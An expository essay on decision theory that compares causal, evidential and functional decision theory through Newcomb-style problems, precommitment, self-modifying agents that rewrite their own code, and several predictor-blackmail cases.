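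Suppose she lives in Hoboken, and a very good predictor left her $10 there if he expected her to stay tonight, or $15 in Secaucus if he expected her to go. She is 75% confident that he expected her to stay, so staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. If she sets off for Secaucus anyway, she becomes more confident that he expected her to go, and once she is more than 40% confident of this, going is worth more. Now suppose a different predictor put $20 in her bank account if he expected her to stay, and $5 is waiting for her in Secaucus whatever he expected. Going is then $5 better, whatever she believes about his prediction. Someone with the same initial beliefs could therefore reasonably stay in the first case and go in the second. Fusco thinks Elga's agent can likewise come to expect to raise her hand when she bets on the laws and to keep it down in the Newcomb problem. If she faces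 both problems at once, she has a new problem with its own payoffs, which is a Newcomb problem only if the bonus for keeping her hand down exceeds the prize for betting correctly.

Fusco gives up the idea that what an agent believes is independent of what she stands to gain, and requires only that an act not look worse than the alternatives as the agent becomes certain of doing it. Going and staying both pass this test with the first predictor, so the theory does not determine which she should do. More seriously, Elga's result about holding things constant applies to any beliefs on which D is more likely than not, including those the agent ends up with. Fusco denies that her approach commits her to saying that the past or the laws depend on the choice, but she still seems to need to explain which of them varies when the agent supposes that she acts otherwise.

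### Exact copies and control over the past

The same issue arises when the correlated event is another agent's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two people who reason the same way and must each choose, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Each player does $1,000 better by defecting, whatever the other does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, CDT recommends defecting in such cases because the players are isolated, and EDT recommends cooperating because their choices are correlated.

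The case for cooperating is strongest if the players are two copies of one deterministic program with identical inputs. They must then make the same choice, so the outcomes in which only one defects are impossible. Even if they were offered a reward for drawing different things on their walls, they would draw the same thing. A player who defects because it gives her a better result whatever her copy does is relying on comparisons that each include an impossible outcome.

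The copy can also be in the past. Suppose someone copies the program on Monday and locks the copy away, and the original chooses on Friday. Monday's state, together with the program and its inputs, already settles what she will choose. If she cooperates, anyone who later runs the copy with the same inputs will see it cooperate. Some one-boxers say that she *controls* what Monday's state leads to but does not *change* it, since it never led to anything else. As Dummett observed, nobody changes the future in that sense either. If she can decide what happens on Saturday in a deterministic world, they see no reason why she cannot also decide what Monday's state was always going to lead to.

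A causal theorist can accept all of these correlations and still object to the word "control". If an outside device had determined Friday's choice, the stored copy would have stayed the same, so her choice does not influence it. Defenders of cooperation reply that this is a different case, because an agent whose choice comes from an outside device no longer runs the same program on the same inputs. The two sides disagree about whether to evaluate a choice by imagining it cut off from its causes, and the example cannot settle that.

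We can avoid saying that the agent influences the past if we distinguish her from her decision procedure. The procedure can run in several places and at several times, and each run influences only what happens after it. If a predictor works through her procedure before filling the box, the procedure influences the contents, even though the agent standing at the boxes does not. The predictor needs to reproduce only the part of her reasoning that deals with simple problems about money, so he may know that she will take one box without being able to guess what she would draw.

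On this account, the agent's procedure also has no influence over anything that happened before it was first run. Nobody had run it by the first moment of 1900, although, if D is true, the state of the world at that moment entails what she will do. The account therefore supports one-boxing when the predictor models her reasoning, but it is not clear that it gives her any reason to raise her hand in "Newcomb on the past".

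### Why a prediction differs from a lesion

FDT centres choice on the agent's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two physical systems "subjunctively depends" on a function when both compute it. They compare the agent and a good predictor's model of the agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, we can be fairly sure that the other will too, although neither influences the other. An imperfect model weakens the dependence but does not eliminate it.

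In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also tends to cause cancer. In one version, 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of those without it get cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. The prizes and probabilities resemble those in Newcomb's problem. An agent following the simplest form of EDT doesn't smoke, but an FDT agent does. In Newcomb's problem, when she imagines her decision procedure giving a different answer, the prediction changes too, because the predictor modelled that procedure. Whether she has the lesion does not change, because nothing about the lesion involves working out what she will decide.

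To show that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion problem, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent would gladly commit to one-boxing before the forecast but would refuse to commit to not smoking, because that would not protect her from cancer. But a causal theorist can explain this difference without FDT, since an early commitment can cause a favourable forecast but cannot remove a lesion.

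FDT's distinction also depends on how the predictor works. Suppose he forecasts whether people will smoke by scanning them for the lesion, and never considers how they reason. His forecasts could be just as accurate as those of someone who models the agent, but they would not depend on her decision procedure in the way FDT requires. An FDT agent who knows only that a predictor is right 99% of the time therefore does not know enough to decide, whereas an EDT agent needs to know only how strongly the forecast is correlated with her choice.

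### If the calculation had a different answer

The main objection to FDT is that nobody has a satisfactory account of what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output. An FDT agent has to consider this for every option but one. If her procedure is a mathematical function, it has only one output for a given input, just as 6288 and 1048 have only one sum, so any other output is impossible. Under the standard theory of counterfactuals, what would follow from a supposition depends on the possible situations most like the actual one in which the supposition is true. If there are none, every counterfactual with that supposition is trivially true. The box would then be full if her procedure gave the other answer, and it would also be empty, so she could not use either counterfactual to compare her options.

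She might answer that she does not yet know what her procedure will output, so she can ask what to expect given each output. But this is how EDT proceeds, and it would bring back the correlation with the lesion, which FDT is supposed to ignore. FDT therefore needs to say which facts vary with the output and which stay the same. For example, it needs to say whether 6289 and 1048 would add up to 7338 if 6288 and 1048 added up to 7337 instead of 7336. It also needs to say whether a twin who reasons almost as she does counts as running the same function. *operationalizing fdt*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, tries to make the theory precise by using graphs to represent these dependencies, but its author still wants to check the graphs against an intuitive notion of "logical causality".

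Causal theorists who accept impossible worlds so they can hold both the past and the laws constant have a similar problem, since they too must say what would happen in situations that could not exist. The objection damages FDT more, though, because FDT relies on such suppositions in every decision, while causal theorists need them only in unusual deterministic cases.

Yudkowsky and Soares mention the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn among those who explored ideas like FDT before them. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012), Spohn argues that causal decision theorists should take one box for causal reasons. He extends the usual model of a choice to include the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause her act. If the predictor bases the forecast on that situation, it is also a cause of what is in the box. Her best decision situation is then one that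 leads her to take one box, and all the causes come before their effects. But the predictor has already studied her by the time she stands in front of the boxes, so she can affect the contents through her decision situation only if we treat her as choosing that situation before the forecast.

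## Committing before the prediction is made

A CDT agent who can bind herself to one-boxing before the forecast will do so, and will even pay for the chance. Suppose the predictor will study her on Monday, fill the closed box or leave it empty on Tuesday, and let her choose on Wednesday. If she binds herself on Sunday, she can expect the one-boxer's $990,000 instead of the two-boxer's $11,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to do it.

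By Monday night she should refuse the same commitment even if it is free. The predictor already has the information he will use, so binding herself would only cost her the $1,000 in the open box. To benefit, she had to commit before the study, even though the box won't be filled for another day. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) credits the philosopher Simon Burgess with explaining, in a 2004 paper, that agents who follow CDT will pay for the chance to commit themselves.

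*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an agent who can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that makes her pay $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Two-boxing would then leave her $1,000 worse off than one-boxing, so a CDT agent who has signed takes one box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, her expected payoff is $690,000 if she signs before the prediction and $11,000 if she doesn't sign. Signing after the prediction leaves her $301,000 worse off than not signing, whatever is in the box, because she pays the fee and gives up the $1,000. An EDT agent doesn't sign at either time, because she will take one box anyway.

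The agent may not know whether the predictor has studied her yet. A free commitment gains her $979,000 if he has not and costs her $1,000 if he has, so under CDT she should accept it if she thinks the chance that he has not is greater than 1 in 980. For the $300,000 contract, that chance has to be above about 31%.

A CDT agent needs a contract, or something like it, because a mere intention may not last until Wednesday. *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (Burgess 2012) compares Newcomb's problem with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. In the puzzle, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. You keep the money whether or not you drink the toxin, so by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink it. If you realise this at midnight, it is hard to see how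 you can form the intention. Burgess concludes that in both problems you can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. The CDT agent has an excellent reason on Sunday to intend to take one box, but if she can drop the intention on Wednesday without penalty, she will, and a good predictor will expect her to.

A CDT agent may pay to undo a commitment that she paid to make. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article on a collaborative reference site, describes one who pays $100 before the prediction to have an assistant threaten to shoot her if she takes the open box. If she later gets an unexpected chance to send the assistant away for another $100, she takes it, even if she believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the closed box empty. In that case she leaves with $800, which is the $1,000 in the open box minus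 her two payments. Her preferences are the same both times, but by the second payment she can no longer affect the prediction.

### Rules that recommend themselves

An agent might choose a rule to follow in all her later decisions instead of binding herself to one act. The philosopher Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that this choice is also a decision problem, so we can use a decision rule to choose which rule to adopt. A rule will recommend a rival for some series of problems and will be *self-recommending* for others.

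Meacham defines a comprehensive strategy as one that assigns an act to every decision problem an agent might face, where a problem consists of her credences, her utilities and the acts available to her. A decision rule can be used to rank these strategies, given some set of credences and utilities. The rule is self-recommending, relative to those credences and utilities, if the strategies that describe its followers are among the ones it ranks best.

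Even a good rule would fail this test in some circumstances. Suppose an agent knows that a coin landed heads and that she will forget this before she can bet on it. She would then prefer a strategy of always betting on heads to following her later, less informed beliefs. This doesn't count against her rule, so Meacham considers only agents who expect to revise their beliefs in the standard way, keep the same utilities and go on following the rule.

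EDT still fails the test when both boxes are transparent. An EDT agent who hasn't yet seen the boxes ranks taking only the first box, whatever it holds, above her own strategy.

For CDT, Meacham uses a case with no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, getting through them all within two minutes. Eating the whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10. Accepting any one piece doesn't affect whether she accepts infinitely many, so each time she is better off accepting. She therefore eats the whole apple and is expelled, for a total of −9. CDT itself ranks a strategy of stopping after 100 pieces far higher, since it would give her nearly all of the apple and let her stay in Eden.

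With a predictor, the result of the test depends on when the agent applies it. On Sunday, a CDT agent ranks the strategy of one-boxing on Wednesday above her own, because adopting it would influence what the predictor finds when it studies her on Monday. On Tuesday, with the study over, she ranks her own strategy higher. CDT therefore recommends itself only when the prediction is already in the past.

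Yudkowsky and Soares say that we would expect the correct theory to endorse its own use. This may be a reasonable requirement, but meeting it is little evidence that a theory is correct. Arbital gives the example of Alphabetical Decision Theory, the rule of always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. Someone who follows this rule would pick it over Causal Decision Theory when asked which theory to adopt.

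### One chance before the copying and one after

Soares and Fallenstein use a Prisoner's Dilemma to show how CDT's advice about self-modification changes with time. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent is a program that follows CDT, and events happen in this order:

1. The agent has a chance to modify itself.
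2. Someone copies it.
3. The agent and the copy each have a chance to modify themselves.
4. They play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other.

At step 1, the agent works out what would happen if it left itself alone. The copy would also be a CDT agent, both would defect, and each would get 1. If instead the agent makes itself cooperate with its copy, the copy will have the same modification, both will cooperate, and each will get 2. The modification influences what the copy will be like, so CDT recommends making it. (The original would do better still if only the copy cooperated, but we can suppose that neither program can tell which of the two it is.)

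Now suppose the agent missed this chance and has reached step 3. Let *p* be its credence that the other program will cooperate. If the agent modifies itself to cooperate, it can expect 2*p*. If it stays as it is and defects, it can expect 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Modification lowers its expected payoff by 1 whatever the value of *p*, so CDT recommends against it. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

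At step 3, the agent treats the copy's decision about whether to modify itself as fixed. The calculation would be correct for an outsider who could reprogram only one of them. The outsider should make that one defect, because the other would not change.

Soares and Fallenstein generalise from this case. At any time *t*, CDT recommends that an agent modify itself so that from then on it does whatever would have been best by causal reasoning carried out at *t*. This successor to CDT, often called Son-of-CDT, does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after *t* but still does badly in those that began earlier. The agent's preferences are the same at step 1 and step 3, but the moment from which it works out the effects of its options changes. The successor keeps that moment fixed.

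This result assumes that an agent's self-modification affects only what comes later. Someone who thinks the agent's decision at step 3 is in effect also the copy's decision would say that CDT goes wrong by making this assumption. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies which agent designs would preserve themselves if they could rewrite their own code. Its general framework does not include the assumption, and the description of each decision problem instead specifies whether a modification affects only the future.

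### Rewriting at noon

Suppose a CDT agent gains the ability to rewrite herself at noon, and knows that in the afternoon she will meet three Newcomb predictors, each with his own pair of boxes. The first will study her at one o'clock, the second studied her at eleven, and the third made his forecast before she existed, as in Meacham's version of the problem. Each is right about 99% of the time about what she ends up doing, so the second and third must have taken the rewriting into account.

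She wants her successor to take one box from the one o'clock predictor, because he will study whatever she becomes at noon, but to take both boxes from the other two predictors, because she can no longer influence what their boxes contain.

| When the predictor studied her | What her successor takes | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One o'clock | One box | $990,000 |
| Eleven o'clock | Both boxes | $11,000 |
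| Before she existed | Both boxes | $11,000 |

She can expect $1,012,000 in total. If she had not rewritten herself, she could have expected $33,000. Someone who takes one box from all three predictors can expect $2,970,000.

The agent could have avoided losing to the predictor that made its forecast at eleven o'clock by rewriting herself at ten, but she had no such chance with the predictor that made its forecast before she existed. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes the "ex ante" point of view as that of an agent asking what she would have wanted to commit to at some earlier time, which may be hypothetical. For the second predictor, that time has to be hypothetical, because the agent did not exist when a commitment would have helped.

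According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the successor's choice between one box and both depends on whether the predictor's knowledge is causally downstream of the moment when the CDT agent wrote the successor's code. Whether the prediction comes before or after noon is only a rough guide. Suppose a predictor starts at one o'clock with a copy of her code saved at eleven, and works out from it both how she will rewrite herself and what the result will do. He does all his work after noon, but nothing he relies on is an effect of the rewriting, so the successor takes both boxes. Any agents the successor later creates apply the same test, still based on that original moment.

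The successor treats copies of itself in the same way. It cooperates with a copy made after noon and defects against one made before. Arbital points out that the older copy will also have rewritten itself when it gained the power to do so, and now follows exactly the same rule, so the two opponents differ only in their history.

### Would she write the exception?

Some people who have discussed the successor online doubt that a CDT agent would build one that makes an exception for old forecasts. They point out that she will choose the successor whose creation has the best results. A successor that takes one box from every predictor ends up richer than one with the exception, and she can have the richer one only by building it. She would refuse at noon to commit herself about a single old forecast, but that does not show which complete successor she would prefer. They add that if she turns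 herself into a thorough one-boxer at noon, the eleven o'clock predictor will very probably have foreseen it and filled the box, so she seems to have no motive for writing the exception.

The eleven o'clock predictor is a good test of this argument. Suppose that at noon the agent expects to include the exception. She trusts the predictor, so she is 99% confident that his box is empty. Under CDT, this confidence stays the same when she compares her options. If she includes the exception, her successor will take both boxes, which she expects to be worth $11,000. If she leaves it out, her successor will take one box, which she expects to be worth $10,000. Now suppose that she expects to leave the exception out. She is then 99% confident that the box is full, so leaving it out is worth $990,000 and including it is worth $991,000. Whatever she expects to do, including the exception is worth $1,000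 more to her, so she has a motive to write it.

The objection wrongly assumes that the forecast would match whichever successor she built. An EDT or FDT agent would reason this way, but a CDT agent would not. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) attributes CDT's losses to the way it disconnects an agent's action from her disposition. Here the action is the rewriting. At eleven, the predictor studied the disposition that leads her to rewrite herself as she does at noon. When she considers rewriting herself differently, she imagines the new code but holds that disposition fixed. So if she can write any rule without penalty, her successor will have the split form.

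The critics are right, though, that her attitude to old forecasts does not settle the matter if her options are more limited. Suppose she can only stay as she is or become a thorough one-boxer. By her own calculation, switching gains her $979,000 from the one o'clock predictor and loses her $1,000 with each of the other two, a net gain of $977,000, so she switches. The other two predictors have very probably foreseen this and filled their boxes, and she can expect the full $2,970,000. Giving her more control over what she becomes, by also letting her include the exception, leaves her worse off, because she will include it and her expected winnings will fall to $1,012,000.

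The cost of the exception matters for the same reason. The exception is worth $1,000 to her for each old forecast, so with two such forecasts she would leave it out if writing it cost her more than $2,000. She also has to consider whether her successor can tell when a predictor got his information. If the successor cannot, the earlier calculation applies, and she will want it to take one box whenever the chance that the predictor learned about her after noon is greater than 1 in 980.

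When a CDT agent rewrites herself, the rule she adopts also depends on which predictors she expects to meet. Arbital describes a predictor who puts the million in the box only for agents who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. If a CDT agent expected to meet only this predictor tomorrow, she would rewrite herself to choose alphabetically. Arbital claims only that the rewritten agent will "in general" resemble FDT for correlations that arise after the rewriting and CDT for those that arose before it. This seems right for an agent who can easily adopt any rule, can tell old predictions from new ones, and expects predictors to care only about what she does.

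A blackmailer who has an old copy of the agent's code could exploit the exception, as Soares and Fallenstein point out.

### What an EDT agent must do before she looks

An EDT agent gains nothing from making a commitment as long as the box stays closed, no matter how long ago the predictor studied her. In the noon example, she would get about $990,000 from each of the three predictors without rewriting herself.

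Her difficulty starts when she can see the contents. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in the second box if he expects her to take only that box when she sees the money there. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives expected winnings of $11,000 for both CDT and EDT agents, since both will take whatever they see. The paper gives $990,010 for an agent who has bound herself to take only the second box if it is full. She has a 99% chance of finding the million and taking it, and a 1% chance of finding the second box empty and taking the $1,000.

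Before the predictor studies them, both CDT and EDT agents would commit to leaving the $1,000. Afterward, a CDT agent would refuse. Meacham notes that an EDT agent would still commit if she had not yet seen what is in the boxes. Committing would be evidence that the predictor foresaw it and put the million in the box, while not committing would be evidence that he left the box empty. She could commit even if he made his prediction before she was born, in which case a CDT agent would never have a good time to commit. Once the EDT agent sees the million, though, committing would only cost her $1,000.

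Meacham also discusses a case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which the evidence comes from what the predictor says. The Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

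If the predictor tells an EDT agent that she will win her bet, she bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 and a winning bet on the Yankees pays only $1. If he tells her that she will lose, she still bets on the Red Sox, because she would lose $1 instead of $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox in every game. Over ten games, she can expect to win once and lose nine times, for a net loss of $7. A CDT agent ignores the predictions because they have no influence on the games. She always bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. An EDT agent who could bind herself would commit to betting on the Yankees, but she would have to do so before the predictor told her anything.

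An EDT agent needs a commitment only against nearly conclusive evidence about what is in the box. Suppose the box is closed and a witness who is right 99% of the time says that it is full. If the agent takes both boxes, her choice is as strong a sign that the box is empty as the witness's report is that it is full. She would then think the million 50% likely, so two-boxing is worth $501,000. She still prefers one-boxing, which is worth nearly $1,000,000. With these prizes, she would switch to two boxes only if the witness were wrong less than about once in 100,000 reports.

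She could also avoid the evidence by leaving the closed box unopened until she has chosen. Everitt and colleagues define two versions of EDT for agents who make a series of choices. The agent treats only her next act as evidence in one version, and her whole future policy in the other. In both, she refuses to look. Considering the whole policy does not remove the problem, since both versions allow only plans that she would still want to carry out at every later step. If the boxes are transparent from the start, she cannot refuse to look, so only a commitment will help.

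If an EDT agent rewrote herself at noon, the exceptions in her new code would concern what she had already seen. Suppose all three predictors use transparent boxes, and at half past eleven she saw a million dollars in the eleven o'clock predictor's box. She would have her successor take both of his boxes, but take only one box from each of the others if it saw the million there, including the predictor who made his forecast before she existed. With that last predictor, she would have the same trouble as a CDT agent only if she came into existence already looking at a full box, because she would never have had a time when committing herself seemed worthwhile.

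## Blackmail by someone who can predict the answer

The predictors so far have all offered the agent a prize. A predictor might instead threaten her, and he would want to know in advance whether she would give in. Soares and Fallenstein describe three cases in which an honest researcher tries to get $100 million out of a program that has grown rich on the stock market and could lose $150 million. The researcher can work out from the program's source code exactly what it would do. The sums are the same in all three cases, but the prediction is connected to the loss in a different way each time, so an agent following a given theory may refuse one demand and give in to another.

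### A threat that only payers receive

In Counterfactual Blackmail, events happen in this order:

1. The researcher obtains the agent's source code.
2. He works out whether the agent would pay if he threatened it.
3. If he is confident that it would, he plants a virus that will crash the market a day later. Otherwise he does nothing.
4. He shows the agent that the virus is in place and demands $100 million.
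5. If the agent pays, the virus stays inactive. If it refuses, the agent and the researcher each lose at least $150 million.

Suppose the virus is in place. Paying costs the agent $100 million and refusing costs it $150 million, so a CDT agent pays. An EDT agent also pays, because it already knows the virus is there and refusing would not be evidence otherwise. The researcher can predict this, so he plants the virus and collects the money. He would not have planted it if the agent had been disposed to refuse, because a failed threat costs him $150 million.

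The agent is in much the same position as someone looking into a transparent box. Before the researcher had the code, it would have advised itself differently. At that point, a policy of paying costs $100 million and a policy of refusing costs nothing, so a version of CDT that chooses the best policy and keeps to it refuses.

An FDT agent also refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares show this with their Mechanical Blackmail case, in which a blackmailer's program will publish something that costs both parties $1,000,000 unless the victim pays $1,000. The agent imagines her decision procedure giving each answer. If the answer is "pay", the blackmailer foresees this and she loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", the blackmailer foresees that and never runs the program. She therefore refuses even with the blackmail letter in her hand, because she reasons that if her procedure's answer were "refuse", she would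 never have received it. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this conclusion is odd.

### A letter that is good news for those who pay

In Evidential Blackmail, an agent has invested in a company, and there is a rumour that a scandal will force out the company's head. The agent thinks the rumour is 0.4% likely to be true and would lose $150 million if it were.

1. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal.
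2. He predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain letter.
3. He sends the letter if there is no scandal and he predicts that the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it will refuse. Otherwise he sends nothing.
4. The letter explains this procedure, without revealing whether there is a scandal, and asks for $100 million.
5. The agent pays or refuses.

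Yudkowsky and Soares call their version XOR Blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two parts is true. Their letter is about termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage, and its sender asks for $1,000.

After reading the letter, an EDT agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses only the $100 million, but if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. Paying would be better news, so it pays. But the comparison is very different if we include the cases where no letter comes.

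| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | Letter comes, loses $100 million | No letter, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Policy of refusing | No letter, loses nothing | Letter comes, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

The average loss from a policy of paying is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. The average loss from a policy of refusing is 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. A scandal is equally likely under either policy, so paying costs an extra $99.6 million on average and changes only the circumstances in which the letter arrives. An EDT agent that considered this before any letter came would prefer the policy of refusing, and would bind itself to it if it could.

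Let *s* be the agent's credence in the scandal after reading the letter. CDT refuses because refusing has an expected cost of $150 million × *s*, and paying costs $100 million more. FDT also refuses, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two theories disagree about what would have happened if the agent had paid. Suppose each agent has refused and does have termites. The CDT agent thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and still have had termites, which implies that an infallible predictor would have been wrong. The FDT agent thinks that if she had been going to pay, the letter would not have come.

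Lewis accused EDT of "managing the news", and this case supports the charge better than Newcomb's problem does. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but deny that Newcomb's problem establishes it, since FDT and some other theories also take one box there. But FDT and EDT disagree in Evidential Blackmail. Price's appeal to self-knowledge in the smoking gene case doesn't help EDT here. The letter connects the scandal with the payment itself, so an EDT agent who knows all her urges and beliefs still pays.

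An evidential theorist could answer that we should compare only agents who received the letter. Of these, payers lose $100 million and refusers lose $150 million. But the refusers' loss comes from a scandal that payment would not have prevented, and the comparison leaves out the many refusers who lost nothing because no letter came. The answer is consistent with EDT, but it gives people no reason to accept EDT if they doubt that agents should pay in order to get evidence that there is no scandal.

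The researcher also has to be very accurate for this demand to work. Suppose he knows whether there is a scandal but is wrong 1% of the time about whether the agent will pay. Most letters to refusers would then be mistakes, because scandals are so rare. Given the letter and a refusal, the chance of a scandal is 0.004 × 0.99 ÷ (0.004 × 0.99 + 0.996 × 0.01), or about 28%. The expected cost of refusing is then about $43 million, which is less than the demand, so EDT refuses too. With these figures, EDT pays only if he is wrong less than about 0.2% of the time. A smaller demand can work even if the sender is wrong much more often. If the termites are as likely as the scandal, at 0.4%, EDT will pay the $1,000 even to a sender who is wrong 10% of the time.

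Yudkowsky objects in *termite dilemma* that this is not what people normally mean by blackmail. The sender did not put the termites there and does not threaten to do anything. This affects what the case can show about threats, because someone who refuses the letter gives up only reassurance, while refusing in Counterfactual Blackmail means giving up a chance to prevent a loss.

### A blackmailer with an old copy of the code

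In Retro Blackmail, the virus returns, and the agent has a chance to protect itself.

1. The agent begins to run on its original code.
2. The researcher obtains a copy of that code.
3. The agent has a chance to modify itself so that it will never pay.
4. The researcher uses the old copy to predict whether the agent will modify itself and whether it will pay.
5. He plants the virus only if he is confident that it will pay.
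6. If he has planted the virus, the agent pays $100 million or loses $150 million.

Making the change looks like an obvious precaution. If the old code describes an agent that would protect itself at step 3, the researcher will see this and leave it alone. But a CDT agent declines the change. It cannot influence what the old copy contains, so it treats the researcher's decision as fixed and compares its losses like this:

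| | The researcher plants the virus | He does not |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the change | $150 million | $0 |
| Declines the change | $100 million | $0 |

The change matters only if the virus is coming, in which case it stops the agent from taking the cheaper option. Let *q* be the agent's credence that the researcher will plant the virus. Accepting the change has an expected cost of $150 million × *q*, and declining it has an expected cost of $100 million × *q*, so accepting makes the agent worse off by $50 million × *q*. The agent would be indifferent only if it were certain that no virus was coming.

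An agent that is certain of the virus would therefore give up anything less than $50 million to avoid the change. Soares and Fallenstein put the figure at $49 million. They note that the exact amount depends on how confident the agent is that the program the researcher studies would also decline the change, and that the agent could consistently be certain of this. Such an agent could spend $49 million to remain open to blackmail and then pay the researcher $100 million, while an agent that accepted the change would have lost nothing.

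Offering the change before the researcher obtained the code would not help. In Counterfactual Blackmail, he reads the code as it is when he obtains it, so an earlier change would affect his forecast. Here he reads the original version, which the agent cannot change. The successor a CDT agent would write for itself also pays, for the same reason.

An agent that respects logical dependence reasons differently at step 3 and accepts the change. The researcher forecasts what the original code does when offered this change, and the agent is now working out the same thing. If the agent accepts, a researcher who forecasts correctly predicts this and plants no virus. If it declines, a researcher who forecasts correctly predicts that it will decline and later pay, and the agent loses $100 million.

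Such an agent doesn't need the change. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a procedure based on updateless decision theory (UDT), a forerunner of FDT that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. The procedure ranks the possible results from best to worst, which are losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. Starting with the best, it searches for a policy that it can prove would lead to that result. It finds no proof that paying leads to losing nothing, because the researcher blackmails an agent that pays. It does find a proof for refusing, because the researcher's copy of the agent would also refuse and he would send no threat, so it selects refusal. The procedure works only when the result is provable, so it gives no guidance about a researcher who sometimes makes mistakes.

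The theories therefore divide as follows. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from how the theory works. Soares and Fallenstein or Yudkowsky and Soares state the others, in some cases for the Mechanical or XOR version of the dilemma.

| | CDT | EDT | CDT applied to policies | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Blackmail | Pays | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Evidential Blackmail | Refuses | Pays | Refuses* | Refuses |
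| Retro Blackmail | Declines the change and pays | Accepts the change* | Pays | Refuses* |

In Evidential Blackmail, CDT applied to policies refuses because no policy affects the scandal, and a policy of paying only adds to the agent's losses. In Retro Blackmail, EDT accepts the change as long as the agent doesn't know whether there is a virus, because accepting is evidence that the researcher foresaw it and planted none. An EDT agent pays if it has no chance to change, or if it first considers changing after it has seen the virus. The last entry for FDT carries over the verdict that Soares and Fallenstein give for UDT.

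### One dollar to avoid ruin

FDT's record in the table looks better than its rivals', but that record depends on refusing to pay after the threat has arrived. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks you to imagine that you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if exposed. You can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely well but not infallibly, so even someone who would refuse might get a threat. You are also certain that you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone.

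Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under FDT, refusing can be the right choice, because a person who refuses would probably not have received the threat. He asks how this is relevant once you have received the threat and can no longer choose to avoid it.

Defenders of FDT reply that blackmailers seldom threaten refusers. Refusers may lose much less if we consider everyone a good predictor might target, and not only the few refusers he threatens by mistake. One commenter on Schwarz's post adds that a blackmailer who never made mistakes could never threaten a refuser, so we could not count a threatened refuser's ruin against FDT. Schwarz answers that he meant a fallible blackmailer, who could threaten a refuser by mistake.

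Schwarz accepts much of this reply. He agrees that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, and that someone designing an agent should consider which threats it will attract. But he thinks a better test of a theory is how well its followers do in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. By that test CDT does better, because it saves the person under threat from ruin. He admits that he cannot prove his test is the right one, and that neither side can establish its verdict from neutral premises. The reply gives a good reason to *be* a refuser before the forecast, but it gives the person holding the letter a reason to refuse only if she should still choose from that earlier position, which Schwarz denies.

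Another reply is that you may not know whether the threat is real. Soares and Fallenstein say that their policy-choosing agent acts as if it could not tell whether it was seeing the virus or was only part of the blackmailer's prediction. A defender of FDT who writes online as dxu goes further, arguing that a person who refuses is very probably a hypothetical version of herself whom the blackmailer is considering. Schwarz responds that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

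The reply is more convincing if the blackmailer makes his forecast by running a copy of the agent, because the copy might see the same message. Suppose the agent in Counterfactual Blackmail cares about the real agent's money even if it is the copy. If it is the copy, refusing saves the real agent $100 million, and if it is the real agent, refusing costs $50 million. Even by causal reasoning, it should then refuse if it thinks it has more than a one-in-three chance of being the copy. But this argument does not help against a blackmailer who only studies the agent's code or the victim's character.

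Schwarz also suggests that we can get the benefits of refusing without FDT. A CDT agent with a strong enough sense of pride will refuse because it would rather suffer the loss than submit. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the agent would have to mind submitting more than losing $50 million. The researcher would see this in the code and leave the agent alone. In Retro Blackmail, the pride would have to be in the original code. Schwarz thinks this is a better way to design an agent for a world like ours. A commenter named James objects that this approach confuses an agent's goals with its strategy for reaching them. Pride is also less flexible than FDT, since a proud agent refuses even when the blackmailer would have threatened it regardless of its disposition.

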